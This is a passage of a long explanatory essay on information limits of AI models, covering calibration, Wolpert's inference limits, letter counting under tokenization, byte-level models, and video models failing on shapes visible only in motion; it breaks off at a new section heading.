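A model cannot tell a missing signal from chance by examining its input, but it may still be able to tell that it is uncertain. A model is calibrated if, for example, the things it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, point out that a calibrated model can still lack relevant information. A model that ignored the text and always gave each token a probability equal to its overall frequency would be perfectly calibrated. Likewise, 50% is the correct confidence for both the hidden coin and the meaningless one.

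Uncertainty can still be a useful prompt to gather more information. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (Hoarau, Destercke and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses it this way. The system starts with the cheapest kind of measurement. If that doesn't narrow the answer to one option with enough confidence, the system estimates whether the cause is too few training examples or too little information in the input. One version does this by comparing the predictions of several networks. It requests more examples when the networks disagree, and another kind of measurement when each network's predictions are uncertain.

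The researchers tried this on hospital records covering eight diseases. From basic data such as age, weight and blood pressure, the model identified 0% of *E. coli* infections. Adding blood tests raised this to 2%, and adding the results of bacterial cultures raised it to 40%. For alcoholic cirrhosis, nearly all the improvement came from the blood tests, which raised detection from 1% to 59%. But detection of high blood fats fell from 77% to 66% when the blood tests were added. Extra input can never lower the best possible performance, but a model still has to learn to use it.

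A second experiment, on ten groups of insects, compared the effect of better input with that of more data. A model that used DNA sequences reached 84.5% accuracy after 1,000 training examples, while one that used photographs and locations reached 59.0% after 20,000.

This is good evidence that a system can detect when its input is too poor. But the researchers had given it a list of other measurements to try. If the coin were truly random, the system would try every measurement on the list and then decline to answer. It would do the same if the list lacked the measurement it needed.

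### Wolpert's limit on inference

The blogger made a stronger claim, that any single system has blind spots it cannot detect from the inside. The closest thing to a proof is in the physicist David Wolpert's *Physical limits of inference* (2007), which analyses observation, prediction and memory together.

Wolpert defines an inference device as anything with a setup and a conclusion. The setup is how someone configures the device, including the question they ask it, and the conclusion is yes or no. A device infers a quantity if, for every question of the form "does the quantity have this value?", some setup guarantees the right conclusion in every possible universe that contains that setup.

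Every device fails to infer something. For example, no device can correctly answer the question "Will this device's conclusion be no?", because both yes and no would be wrong. More computing power doesn't help, and neither does programming the correct answer into the device beforehand. Wolpert stresses in a later paper, *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), that the device need not be able to think about itself. The question can be about some future state of the universe that depends on what the device displays now.

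This supports the blogger less than it seems to, because Wolpert also proves that for every quantity there is some device that infers it. His proof of the limitations constructs a separate question for each device out of that device's own conclusion, and does not identify a fact that every device must miss. That has little in common with being unable to receive infrared light. The proof also concerns guarantees, and a device without one may still be right about most things most of the time. Wolpert says of these limitations that "often they are not relevant".

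Another of the results bears on using several systems. No two devices can infer each other if people can set up each one independently of the other. If they could, someone could set the first device to match the second's conclusion and the second to give the opposite of the first's, and both settings cannot succeed at once. A second device can therefore answer the question that the first cannot, but the first cannot then also infer the second.

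### Whether models ask for what they lack

Language models often face questions that leave out necessary context, a milder problem than lacking a sense. The title of *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) is an example, since the answer depends on which championship and which year. In the study, leading models did significantly worse on such questions than on complete ones. When the researchers added the missing context to the question and kept the same correct answer, performance consistently improved, as one would expect if the context had raised the highest performance the models could reach.

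In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice that information is missing and act on it. They used 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge, removed a known number of facts from most of them, and let the models ask for one fact at a time. In their example, a model has to identify an animal that can swim, which could be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. To be sure of telling all four apart, the model needs to know about gills, eggs and feathers.

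The models generally recognised that something was missing but underestimated how much. In logic problems with two missing facts, they guessed too low about four times as often as too high. They often stopped asking before they had enough facts to settle the answer, and telling them how many they needed helped only slightly. They answered the logic problems correctly when given all the missing facts, so reasoning was not the obstacle there.

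Final scores can hide this weakness. Huang and colleagues found that a 30-billion-parameter model got roughly 60–70% of cases right on MediQ, an earlier test of medical questioning, using only the incomplete starting information. Their own test repeats each problem with every possible answer to prevent such lucky guesses.

Other work suggests that models detect more than they act on. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that language models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask clarifying questions. Training may be able to change this. Rewarding models for reasoning more efficiently made them better at declining to answer when a task lacked essential information, according to *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026).

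The models that Huang and colleagues tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, are no longer the strongest available, and newer ones may ask better questions. Modern models had already nearly mastered the simplest school-maths problems in the set. But the tests are also easier than noticing a signal that never reaches the model. In four of the five subjects, the researchers gave the models a list of the facts they could ask for. The text of a question also often makes it fairly obvious that something is missing, whereas a recording cut off at 8 kHz contains no such hint.

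### Changing the input

The data-processing inequality applies to a given X. A system that obtains a second input, X′, has a new limit:

I(X,X′;Y) = I(X;Y) + I(X′;Y|X)

The last term is the information the new input provides that the old one didn't. Herschel's thermometer provided such information about infrared light, and a bacterial culture provides it about *E. coli*.

In the exclusive-or task, adding a second sensor that records B raises R* from 0 to 1, even though B alone is as useless as A alone. A system that evaluated possible inputs one at a time, by how much each revealed about the answer, would discard both. To detect the gain, it would have to measure how much each input added to those it already had.

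Not every tool provides a new input in this sense. Majumdar lists calculators among the tools that raise the ceiling, but a calculator that works only on numbers in the prompt adds no information about Y. By Majumdar's own theorem, it leaves the ceiling unchanged, though it may help the model get closer to it. Code that goes back to an original sound file can raise the ceiling, as can going back to the original measurements when the model has only a written description of them.

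## Letters hidden inside tokens

The best-known gap in language models concerns spelling. According to Cambridge Mathematics' *Can AI really do maths or is it just guessing cleverly?*, people began widely discussing the question "How many r's are in strawberry?" around mid-2024 because many models answered two. Language Log's *AI counting again* later reported that one version of Google's Gemini 2.0 still answered two while another answered three. Language models don't receive individual letters, much as the audio model receives no input above 8 kHz. But tokens preserve the letters, unlike the audio encoder, which discards the sound above that limit.

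### How letters become tokens

Developers usually build a model's vocabulary of tokens with a method called byte-pair encoding. The vocabulary starts with the 256 possible values of a byte, the unit in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually takes three. A program searches a large collection of text for the most common pair of neighbouring symbols, then adds the merged pair to the vocabulary as a new symbol. It repeats this until the vocabulary is large enough, typically 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens to Agents*).

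Suppose the whole collection consists of "berry" five times, "dry" four times, "bet" three times and "ferry" twice. The letters r and y occur side by side 11 times, more than any other pair, so the program merges them first.

| Merge | New token | Occurrences of the pair | "berry" is now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ry | 11 | b, e, r, ry |
| 2 | be | 8 | be, r, ry |
| 3 | rry | 7 | be, rry |
| 4 | berry | 5 | berry |

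After four merges, "berry" is a single token, while "ferry" still takes three (f, e and rry). The software converts new text by applying the same merges in the same order.

*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) shows that GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into str, aw and berry. Each token has a number, which selects one row from a table of embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the token inside the network, and training adjusts it. The table in Qwen3.8-27B, a Chinese open-weight model, has 248,320 rows of 5,120 numbers each. GPT-4 receives "strawberry" as three embeddings, one for each token. The first token contains one r and the third contains two, but nothing in the design puts this information into the embeddings.

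### Why the letters are not lost

Each token stands for a fixed string, and joining the strings restores the text exactly, so two different words never become the same tokens. The tokens therefore determine how many r's a word contains, and the data-processing inequality doesn't rule out a perfect score on counting them. The model lacks only the string that each token stands for, and it can learn this from its training text.

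That text contains many clues. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) traces the learning partly to merge rules and spelling regularities, and partly to meaning and grammar. For example, a token that behaves like a plural noun probably ends in s. But Rabe and colleagues argue that this is an inefficient way to learn. GPT-4's vocabulary contains 11 versions of "apple", which differ in capitalization and leading characters, and a model has to learn the spelling of each one.

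The network's layers might still blur the letters together after the tokens enter. In October 2025, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost surely does not happen. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Their theorem covers transformers that process text from left to right, as most language models do, and it makes these assumptions:

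- The vocabulary and the maximum length of the input are finite.
- The functions inside the network are real-analytic, which means that a power series describes them exactly around every point.
- The initial parameters come at random from a continuous distribution.
- Training takes a finite number of gradient-descent steps (adjustments that reduce the model's error), with step sizes between 0 and 1.

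Then, with probability one, any two prompts s and s′ satisfy

s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

Here θ stands for the trained parameters and r for the internal state at the last token. The model predicts the next token from r.

The proof treats the squared distance between the final states of two prompts as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing one setting of the parameters where the distance is not zero. Random initial parameters therefore have zero probability of falling in that set. A training step can stretch or bend the space of parameters, but it cannot collapse a region with volume into one without, so the probability is still zero after training.

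Computers round their numbers, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. The team therefore compared the states that 100,000 prompts produced, about five billion pairs, and found no two alike in any of the models. They also recovered 100 prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small's internal states at every position. However, *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports that some different prompts produce identical states when each number in the states has only four bits, but none do with eight.

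The theorem does not show whether a model can use the information. It holds even for an untrained network with random parameters, which cannot spell or count. Two states also count as different no matter how small the difference between them. The theorem therefore rules out lost information as the cause of the strawberry error, but the cause could still be training or computation.

### What the errors depend on

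*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) tested seven models on 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters sampled from a text collection. The models had to reply with only a number, so they could not spell the words out first.

| Task | Example | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count one letter | s in "mississippi" | 77% | 89% |
| Count the different letters | "balloon" | 48% | 66% |
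| Find a letter's first position | e in "cheese" | 44% | 65% |
| Find a letter's last position | n in "cinnamon" | 32% | 63% |

The strawberry question belongs to the easiest of the four tasks. Errors on that task depended more on how often the letter occurred than on how many tokens the word had. For GPT-4o, the best of the seven models, a correct answer had a correlation of −0.34 with the number of occurrences and 0.01 with the number of tokens. When GPT-4o had to locate a letter, the best predictor of errors was the length of the token containing it, with correlations of about −0.25. In several weaker models, the letter's position in the word mattered more. None of these factors explains much alone, since a correlation of −0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation.

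Larger models did not always score better. Mistral-7B counted letters correctly 72% of the time, while Llama-3.3-70B, which is ten times larger, did so 62% of the time. The models rarely miscounted letters in the same words, but most models tended to fail on the same words when they had to find a letter's last position.

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, provides stronger evidence that long tokens cause some of the trouble. It gave eight models English words and random strings of the same lengths. The random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 comparisons with a statistically significant difference, whereas they should have been harder if the models relied on familiarity. Tokenizers split random strings into shorter pieces, averaging 1.9 characters per token against 3.2 for English, so less of the spelling is hidden inside each token.

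Models can also fail to use spelling that they have learned. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models with 2 to 9 billion parameters to count letters in a single step. The correct answers were split evenly between one, two and three, and the models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. But simple classifiers, called probes, trained on the models' internal states at the end of the word recovered the right count more than 80% of the time in most layers. The final layers then lowered the probability of the right answer, and Qwen models mostly answered "1" regardless of the word. The larger models in this range had the same problem.

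But probes can exaggerate what a model has worked out. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) points out that Datta and colleagues ran no control tasks. A word in which a letter occurs three times is usually long, so a probe can score well by reading the word's length. In the first version of Acharya and colleagues' task, length alone predicted the count 44% of the time, compared with 31% for always guessing the most common answer. After they removed such shortcuts, probes still did better than predictions from the word's simple properties in 14 of 16 models. So the information was often available in some form, though Datta and colleagues' 80% probably overstates it.

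### What closed the gap

Larger models are better at spelling, but they are no better at detecting sound above 8 kHz. Acharya and colleagues compared models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, measuring the spelling information stored with a word separately from the information that appears when someone asks about it. The stored information did not grow reliably with model size, and about 70% of it was already in the embeddings. The information that appeared after a question did grow with size, in the later layers. Larger models may therefore be better mainly at using spelling they have already learned, although the study's probes cannot show how. On a simpler task, giving the length of a string, Larni and colleagues found that Qwen3.5 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters scored 70%, 88% and 96%.

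Other remedies can work faster than scale. Several groups have measured them with CUTE, which tests spelling and edits such as swapping letters. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained models of different sizes on tokens and on bytes. *Bolmo* (2025) describes a byte-level version of the open model Olmo 3, and Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, converted Qwen3.8-27B to bytes. The table gives the scores before and after each change. Only the two scores within a row are comparable, because the groups used different models and settings.

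| Change | Source | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge a token model from 0.2 to 3 billion parameters | Wang and colleagues | 69.9 | 80.8 |
| Train a token model further on data that includes spelling tasks | *Bolmo* | 56.9 | 72.9 |
| Use bytes instead, with the same further training data | *Bolmo* | 72.9 | 78.6 |
| Convert Qwen3.8-27B to bytes (both scores without chain of thought) | Zhang and colleagues | 75.2 | 84.0 |

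A fifteenfold increase in size raised the first score by 11 points, while the smallest byte model in the same study already scored 99.2. Spelling tasks made up only about 0.04% of Olmo 3's further training data, and the developers excluded every word in the CUTE test. Even so, the further training added 16 points and switching to bytes added about 6 more, though the rest of the new data may have contributed too.

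Chain of thought lets a token model read the letters in a word without a new vocabulary. When the model writes a word with its letters separated, each letter usually becomes a token that the model can read directly in its next steps. When Larni and colleagues asked for the lengths of English words that take six or more tokens, models answered correctly 75% of the time with reasoning on and 46% with it off, though the two groups did not contain exactly the same models. The benefit varies by task. With four examples to follow, Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy at recognising palindromes (words that read the same backwards) fell from 95% to 89% when reasoning was switched on.

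The problem is trivial for a system that can run programs. A model can write one line of code that counts the r's in "strawberry", and the software converts the tokens back into characters before the code runs. The model has to copy the word correctly but does not need to know how to spell it. Larni and colleagues also recommend this approach for harder tasks, such as extracting the text between two numbered character positions in a long document. Without code, the best model in their study extracted the right text less than 7% of the time.

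Rabe and colleagues added each token's spelling to its embedding. In a model with about 800 million parameters, this raised letter-counting accuracy from 12.6% to 27.4%, but the model never spelled a word backwards correctly. Evidently, a small model can receive the letters and still be unable to do much with them.

### The price of reading bytes

Developers trained early byte-level models such as ByT5 from scratch. By 2026 they could instead convert a large existing model to read bytes. Zhang and colleagues kept the 256 single-byte symbols and the special markers from Qwen3.8's vocabulary, deleted every merged token, and left the rest of the network unchanged. They then trained it for about 179 hours on eight NVIDIA H200 processors. The converted model roughly matched the original on several tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and scored 4 to 6 points lower on others.

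The converted model also produced Chinese text at only a quarter of the speed, because it generates one byte at a time. It was better at manipulating Chinese characters but worse at giving their pronunciations and stroke counts. The original model had encoded almost every Chinese character without using single-byte symbols, so the converted version had to relearn how groups of bytes correspond to facts about characters.

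It is less clear whether bytes are better overall. Wang and colleagues found that byte models predict text better than token models with the same number of parameters, but worse than token models trained with the same amount of computation. They measured this in bits per byte, the model's total error divided by the length of the text in bytes. *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that this measure favours some tokenizers over others even when the models have learned nothing, so small differences may not reflect the models. This bias does not affect the spelling scores. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (2026) also reports a clear advantage for bytes on CUTE but no clear winner on general tests.

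### From strawberries to cranberries

In April 2026 the official ChatGPT account announced that ChatGPT could "at long last" count the r's in "strawberry". Users immediately tried "cranberry", which also has three. A TechRadar reporter asked GPT-5.5 about both words and got the right answer for "strawberry" but two for "cranberry" (TechRadar, 2026). The reporter suspected that OpenAI had hard-coded a fix, but the model may have learned the answer to a famous question from its training data. Either way, a correct answer about "strawberry" is now poor evidence that a model can count letters.

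In a demonstration by the AI software company Opper, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all counted the r's in "strawberry" correctly. Claude Fable 5 spelled the word out and mentioned that some models used to overlook the double r in "berry". It had presumably learned this from text about earlier models' mistakes. *Why the singularity won't be singular* holds that a system cannot detect its own blind spots, but people can describe a known blind spot and a way around it in the training data.

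Language models can lose count even when each item is separate in the input. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models rows of identical items separated by a symbol such as a comma. Among the models whose limit they could establish, the median was 50 items. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and the best model 627. Reasoning did not change the median limit across 77 models that could run with it on or off. Dai and Fan suggest that taking notes while reasoning doesn't help because the items are identical, so a model cannot tell which item a note refers to. The three r's in "strawberry" are far below these limits. Switching from tokens to bytes would not remove the limits, since the items are already separate, but a short program can count a row of any length.

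## Pictures visible only in motion

People group things that move together, which psychologists call the principle of common fate. Motion alone is enough for this grouping, so a camouflaged animal that nobody can find at rest stands out as soon as it moves. *Appearance-free Action Recognition* (2026) describes experiments in which people recognised objects and figures in fields of moving dots, although every single frame looked like random noise. Video-language models, which answer questions about video, have so far failed almost completely at such tasks.

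### How to hide a picture in noise

Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Time Blindness*, built a test called SpookyBench from pictures of this kind. To hide a word, their software fills two sheets with random black and white dots. One sheet shows through the letters and slides in one direction. The other shows everywhere else and slides the opposite way. At time t, the pixel at position (x, y) is

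F_t(x, y) = N_fg(x, y + vt) inside the letters

F_t(x, y) = N_bg(x, y − vt) outside them

Here N_fg and N_bg are the two sheets, and v is their speed. A dot that slides off one edge reappears at the opposite edge.

The dots in each frame are equally random inside and outside the letters, so a single frame contains no word. In videos with dots two or three pixels wide, though, the outline of a letter can cut through a few dots and leave a faint trace. Two neighbouring frames are enough to find the word, because the dots inside the letters shift one way between frames and the dots outside shift the other way. If half the dots are white, the wrong shift matches at about half the pixels by chance, but the probability that it matches at all 20 of 20 independent pixels is about one in a million. A short program could therefore recover the word by trying both shifts around each pixel.

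This resembles the exclusive-or task with two coins, where each coin was useless alone. If M is the hidden shape and F₁ and F₂ are two frames, then

I(F₁;M) = 0 and I(F₂;M) = 0, but I(F₁,F₂;M) > 0

An encoder that summarises each frame separately can easily lose the shape, because the shape depends on the exact positions of the dots. The exact arrangement of noise rarely matters in the ordinary pictures that encoders learn from.

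### The results

SpookyBench contains 451 videos, averaging seven seconds each. They hide 210 words, 184 pictures of objects and 57 moving scenes. For the moving scenes, the researchers took real footage and estimated how far each point was from the camera. The dots move where that distance falls within a chosen range, and stay still elsewhere. Six people watched all the videos, typed what they saw, and were right 98% of the time.

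Upadhyay and colleagues tested 29 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those with a published size had between 2 and 78 billion parameters. Every model scored 0% in every category. Telling the models to look for regions moving in opposite directions did not help. Qwen models tended to answer "clock" or "coffee cup" whatever the video contained, and one model described photographs of cats and buildings. The researchers accepted several labels for each object and scene, checked the answers by hand, and had GPT-4o judge whether any came close, so strict marking was not the cause of the zero scores.

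The most informative experiment used optical flow, an estimate of how far each small part of an image moves between frames. Upadhyay and colleagues computed it with a method that Gunnar Farnebäck published in 2003, long before current neural networks. The method fits a simple curved surface to the brightness around each pixel and estimates movement from how that surface changes. They marked the boundaries between regions that moved differently, drew them onto the noisy frames and gave the result to two of the models.

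| Viewer | Words | Objects | Moving scenes | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, original videos | 98.9% | 98.2% | 94.3% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, original videos | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, edges drawn in | 51.0% | 70.5% | 1.8% | 51.5% |
| GPT-4o, original videos | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, edges drawn in | 56.2% | 83.3% | 3.5% | 59.1% |

The program computed the edges from the video, so they added no information about the hidden picture. The models could recognise the pictures once the outlines were visible in a single frame. They had failed to compare frames, which a classical program does routinely.

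The edges hardly helped the models with moving scenes. Qwen2-VL-7B recognised one of the 57, and GPT-4o recognised two. Limbs that move in different directions and outlines that change shape break the edges into fragments. People still recognised 94% of these scenes, so human vision does more than this simple program.

### Whether the architecture is to blame

Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the models have "a fundamental architectural inability" to process information carried purely by motion, but the experiments support a weaker conclusion. If they were right, the hidden pictures would belong with the signals that are not computable, and training could not help unless developers changed the design.

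Frame sampling alone could explain many of the zeros. Most video models take one frame a second by default, according to *TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), and people cannot see the pictures at that rate either. When Upadhyay and colleagues lowered the frame rate for three people, accuracy fell from 95.6% at 30 frames a second to 59.4% at 10, 12.8% at 5 and 0% at 1. The four models they tested, including GPT-4o, scored 0% at all of these rates, so sampling is not the whole explanation for those four, but it could be for some of the other 25.

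The researchers also trained two models further on 400 SpookyBench videos, with up to 30 passes through the set, and both still scored 0% on the test videos. Training on 100 or 1,100 videos gave the same result. Even 1,100 videos is a small number for what the models had to learn. The label "duck" doesn't indicate that finding the answer requires comparing frames, so a model would have to discover this from a few hundred short answers.

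A few hundred examples can be enough when a model already has most of an ability. In *Chronological Blindness* (Goswami and Deep, 2026), training on 151 examples raised a model's accuracy at estimating the time between two still images from near zero to 43%, compared with about 17% for guessing. The researchers think the model had failed partly because it wasn't following the instructions. The SpookyBench result makes a similar hidden ability unlikely, but it doesn't rule out that a model would learn the task from a million videos, which the SpookyBench software could generate automatically.

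The case against encoders that process several frames jointly rests on one experiment. Upadhyay and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2, which has such an encoder, only to detect whether a video contained a hidden picture. It scored between 52% and 56% on its own training videos, where guessing gives 50%. Large networks can usually memorise a hundred labelled examples, even when the labels are random, so the low score probably reflects a problem with the training procedure or the input. The clips were 256 by 256 pixels, while the original videos were 960 by 540. If the researchers shrank the frames to fit, neighbouring dots would have blurred together, since each was only one to three pixels wide. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0% on the same task, far below guessing, which suggests that it was not giving usable answers.

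Other work shows that a network can do the calculation if someone designs it to. Upadhyay and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matthias Tangemann and others. In that study, a model of motion-sensitive cells in the brain matched people at separating moving dots from their background, while forty deep networks for estimating optical flow failed the same test. A newer system, *GenMatter* (2026), also estimates how dots move to group them into objects.

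*Time Blindness* also reports that accuracy at detecting text was close to 0% below a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.5 decibels and jumped to 85.7% above it, with similar thresholds at 6 decibels for objects and 9 for moving scenes. These figures seem to contradict the score of 0% for every model, and the paper doesn't reconcile them. The most likely explanation is that the threshold experiment used clearer videos. By the paper's basic measure, which compares the strength of the motion edges with the noise in a still frame, the word videos in SpookyBench average −39 decibels, far below the threshold for text. But by its two measures of how consistent the motion is, they average about 8 decibels, above that threshold. If the text in the clearer videos was visible in single frames, the models were reading through noise, and their accuracy is little evidence of whether they can use motion.

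### Signals that disappear inside the model

In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) looked inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the models that had scored 0% on SpookyBench, to find out where models lose information about motion. They distinguish signals that the encoder never captures from signals that it captures but the language model discards.

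Camera movement seems to be a signal of the first kind. The researchers asked eight models whether a camera was panning left or right, tilting up or down, or zooming in or out. The models scored between 14% and 24%, while guessing gives 17% and people score 98%. The researchers then used probes, the simple classifiers that had recovered letter counts from language models, to distinguish four of these movements using Qwen2.5-VL-7B's internal states. Guessing gives 25% on this task, and the probes reached 39% at the encoder and 32–37% at every later stage. The signal was weak from the start and never became clearer, though it might have been present in a form that the probes cannot read.

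The direction of time was a signal of the second kind, captured by the encoder but lost in later layers. When the researchers played a video of a burning candle backwards, the candle grew back, but the model described it as melting. Probes distinguished forward from reversed video with 73% accuracy at the encoder and 68% at the ninth layer of the language model, but only 51% at the eighteenth, where guessing would give 50%. Changes to the later layers could in principle fix this error.

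The encoder's design suggests why SpookyBench is so hard for this model. Sethuraman and colleagues measured no attention between different groups of frames in any of its 32 layers, because the design blocks it. Frames mix only at the beginning, where the encoder combines neighbouring frames in pairs. It applies almost the same filter to both frames, so it roughly averages them and keeps very little of the difference.

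Averaging is a particularly bad way to process the hidden words. Dots sliding up and dots sliding down leave the same kind of smear, so away from the outlines, the average of two frames reveals no more about the word than a single frame does. Averaging should do less damage to the moving scenes, since still dots stay black or white while many moving dots blend into grey. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed on those too, but they were also nearly impossible for the models that had the edges drawn in. The language model compares different moments in the video only after small patches have been summarized, which removes most of the detail about the dots.

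This model's failure is therefore partly architectural, as Upadhyay and colleagues argued, but the architectural cause is one encoder's rule about which frames can interact. The near-identical filters come from training, which could also make them differ. Neither problem affects all transformers. Sethuraman and colleagues could not inspect closed models such as Gemini, which may fail for other reasons.

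A further experiment tested whether the models' difficulty came from comparing frames or from the strangeness of the videos. The researchers cut a picture into quarters and showed them either one after another or together in a grid. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 40% of questions about the picture correctly when the quarters appeared one after another and 76% when they appeared together. Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from 4% to 48%, and people went from 84% to 96%. As with the optical-flow edges, the models did much better when they were shown the same information all at once instead of over time.

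*Why the singularity won't be singular* predicted that a system would be confidently wrong exactly where it is blind, and another of these experiments partly supports that. Sethuraman and colleagues asked six models about the order of steps in a cooking video but gave them ten seconds of black frames. People always noticed. GPT-5-nano correctly answered that the video did not show the steps 57% of the time. The other five did so only 9–18% of the time and usually gave the order expected from a recipe. Not all the SpookyBench models were so confident, and one replied that it could see only random pixels.

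### What larger models gained

Ordinary videos also contain information in their timing, and models do better on these because they can see the objects in every frame. *TimeBlind* uses pairs of videos that show the same things but differ in what happens over time, such as someone shaking a cup or holding it still. Each pair comes with two questions whose answers swap between the videos, and a model must get all four answers right. Guessing would succeed on 6% of pairs, and people succeed on 98%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 48% at one frame a second and 56% at five.

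Increasing the model's size raised scores less than other changes did. Enlarging Qwen3-VL from 8 to 235 billion parameters raised its score from 19.7% to 25.8%. Giving the largest version five frames a second instead of one raised its score to 35.0%, but at ten frames a second it fell to 26.5%. Molmo2, with only 8 billion parameters, scored 31.2% at one frame a second, which Li and colleagues attribute to its design, data and training.

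*VANTAGE-Bench* (Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026) compared small and large versions of four model families on video tasks, mostly with footage from fixed cameras above roads and in warehouses. The table gives scores out of 100 for the smallest and largest version in each family. Scores in different rows are not comparable, because each task has its own measure.

| Task | Qwen3-VL, 2B to 32B | Qwen3.5, 9B to 27B | Cosmos-Reason2, 2B to 32B | Cosmos3, 4B to 64B | Best of 17 models |
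|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about a video | 63.9 → 71.3 | 71.6 → 68.0 | 64.7 → 70.3 | 62.7 → 69.5 | 78.1 |
| Follow one object | 30.4 → 44.2 | 23.5 → 24.4 | 26.9 → 33.1 | 24.7 → 64.7 | 76.0 |
| Find when an event starts and ends | 35.2 → 46.8 | 42.5 → 36.9 | 39.0 → 50.5 | 39.5 → 51.9 | 55.7 |
| Describe every event and give its time | 19.9 → 29.4 | 27.9 → 27.0 | 28.5 → 30.0 | 16.6 → 29.5 | 37.3 |

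In three of the four model families, larger versions were better at finding when an event happened, and the average gain across all four was 7.5 points. But the best scores on the two tasks that required exact times, both from GPT-5.6 Sol, were lower than the best scores on the benchmark's other six tasks. Models often described an event correctly but put it at the wrong time.

Training data seems to explain part of this. Bhat and colleagues compared three models that share a common base but have progressively more training on physical scenes. The score for following an object rose by 26 points, while the score for finding an event's start and end rose by less than 4. The last model is also twice the size of the other two. The researchers suspect that developers have plenty of images with boxes drawn around objects but little video with precise times attached. That would make poor timing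 a failure of learning, which more data could fix. They also caution that their results don't establish a limit on what further scaling might achieve. No model family in the comparison spans more than a sixteenfold range of sizes.

*Watch, Don't Glance* (Hanif, Khan and colleagues, 2026), published in November, confirms that recent models use motion. It tested eleven open-weight models on computer-generated clips, with questions such as where a hidden cup went or which way a gear turned. The best model, Qwen3.6-27B, got 55.6% right, while always choosing the most common answer would give 28.1%. On a smaller set of the questions, three people got 91% right and the highest-scoring model got 61%. When five of the models saw only the last frame, three of them lost 14 to 15 points after an adjustment for guessing. Shuffling the frames lowered two models' scores by about 10 points. Larger models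 again did not reliably score higher. Molmo2-8B slightly outscored a model with 120 billion parameters, though the models ran with different numbers of frames and mostly without a chain of thought.

"Time blindness" is therefore too broad a name for the failure SpookyBench measured. Models can often follow an object that is visible in each frame, and they improve with more frames, better training and, to some extent, greater size. Their blind spot is shapes that are visible only in motion. On those, models with 78 billion parameters did no better than models with 2 billion. A score of 0% could hide gradual progress, though, because a model that had begun to separate the dots might still be unable to name the picture.

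### Newer models and the use of code

Multiple-choice questions can reveal such partial progress. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used them in *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (September 2026), which aimed to create a new kind of CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to tell people from bots. Their 600 videos hide strings of four characters, rotating objects or human actions among moving dots, and the viewer picks one of six answers. People got 99.6% right. Ten models working through a web browser, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, scored between 13.8% and 16.8%, while guessing would give 16.7%.

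The browser is a poor way to test vision, because the models saw the page through screenshots and might never have received two frames close enough together to compare. The researchers therefore also gave the models frames directly, at ten per second. Scores rose only to between 17.0% and 20.9%. Even at that frame rate, people had recognised 59% of the pictures in SpookyBench, though its videos were different.

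When Zhang and colleagues removed the background dots and again supplied the frames directly, nine of the ten models read every string of characters. Like the result with optical-flow edges, this shows that the models could read the text once something else had separated it from the background. Removing the background dots was not enough for the videos of human actions, which show a person as a few moving points. No model identified more than about a third of these actions, while people in the browser version identified all of them.

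Neither SpookyBench nor the CAPTCHA study let the models write code to analyse the videos. A system that can run code could do for itself what Upadhyay and colleagues did for GPT-4o, since common image-processing software includes Farnebäck's method. The system could compute the edges, save them as a still picture and view it. Judging by the scores with edges drawn in, this should work for more than half of the hidden words and objects, if the system has the original file and not just a few sampled frames. It would also have to come up with this approach, which the SpookyBench prompts make easy by stating that the content is visible only through changes over time.

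## Limits that more width does not remove

The SpookyBench results don't show whether the architecture or the training caused the failures. These causes are easier to separate for two other tasks, because computer scientists have proved what a given design can and cannot do. One task is following a long series of swaps, where the obstacle is the number of layers in a transformer. The other is finding documents with a search engine that stores one list of numbers per document, where the obstacle is the length of that list. In both tasks, the input contains everything needed for the right answer.

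### Five cups and a list of swaps

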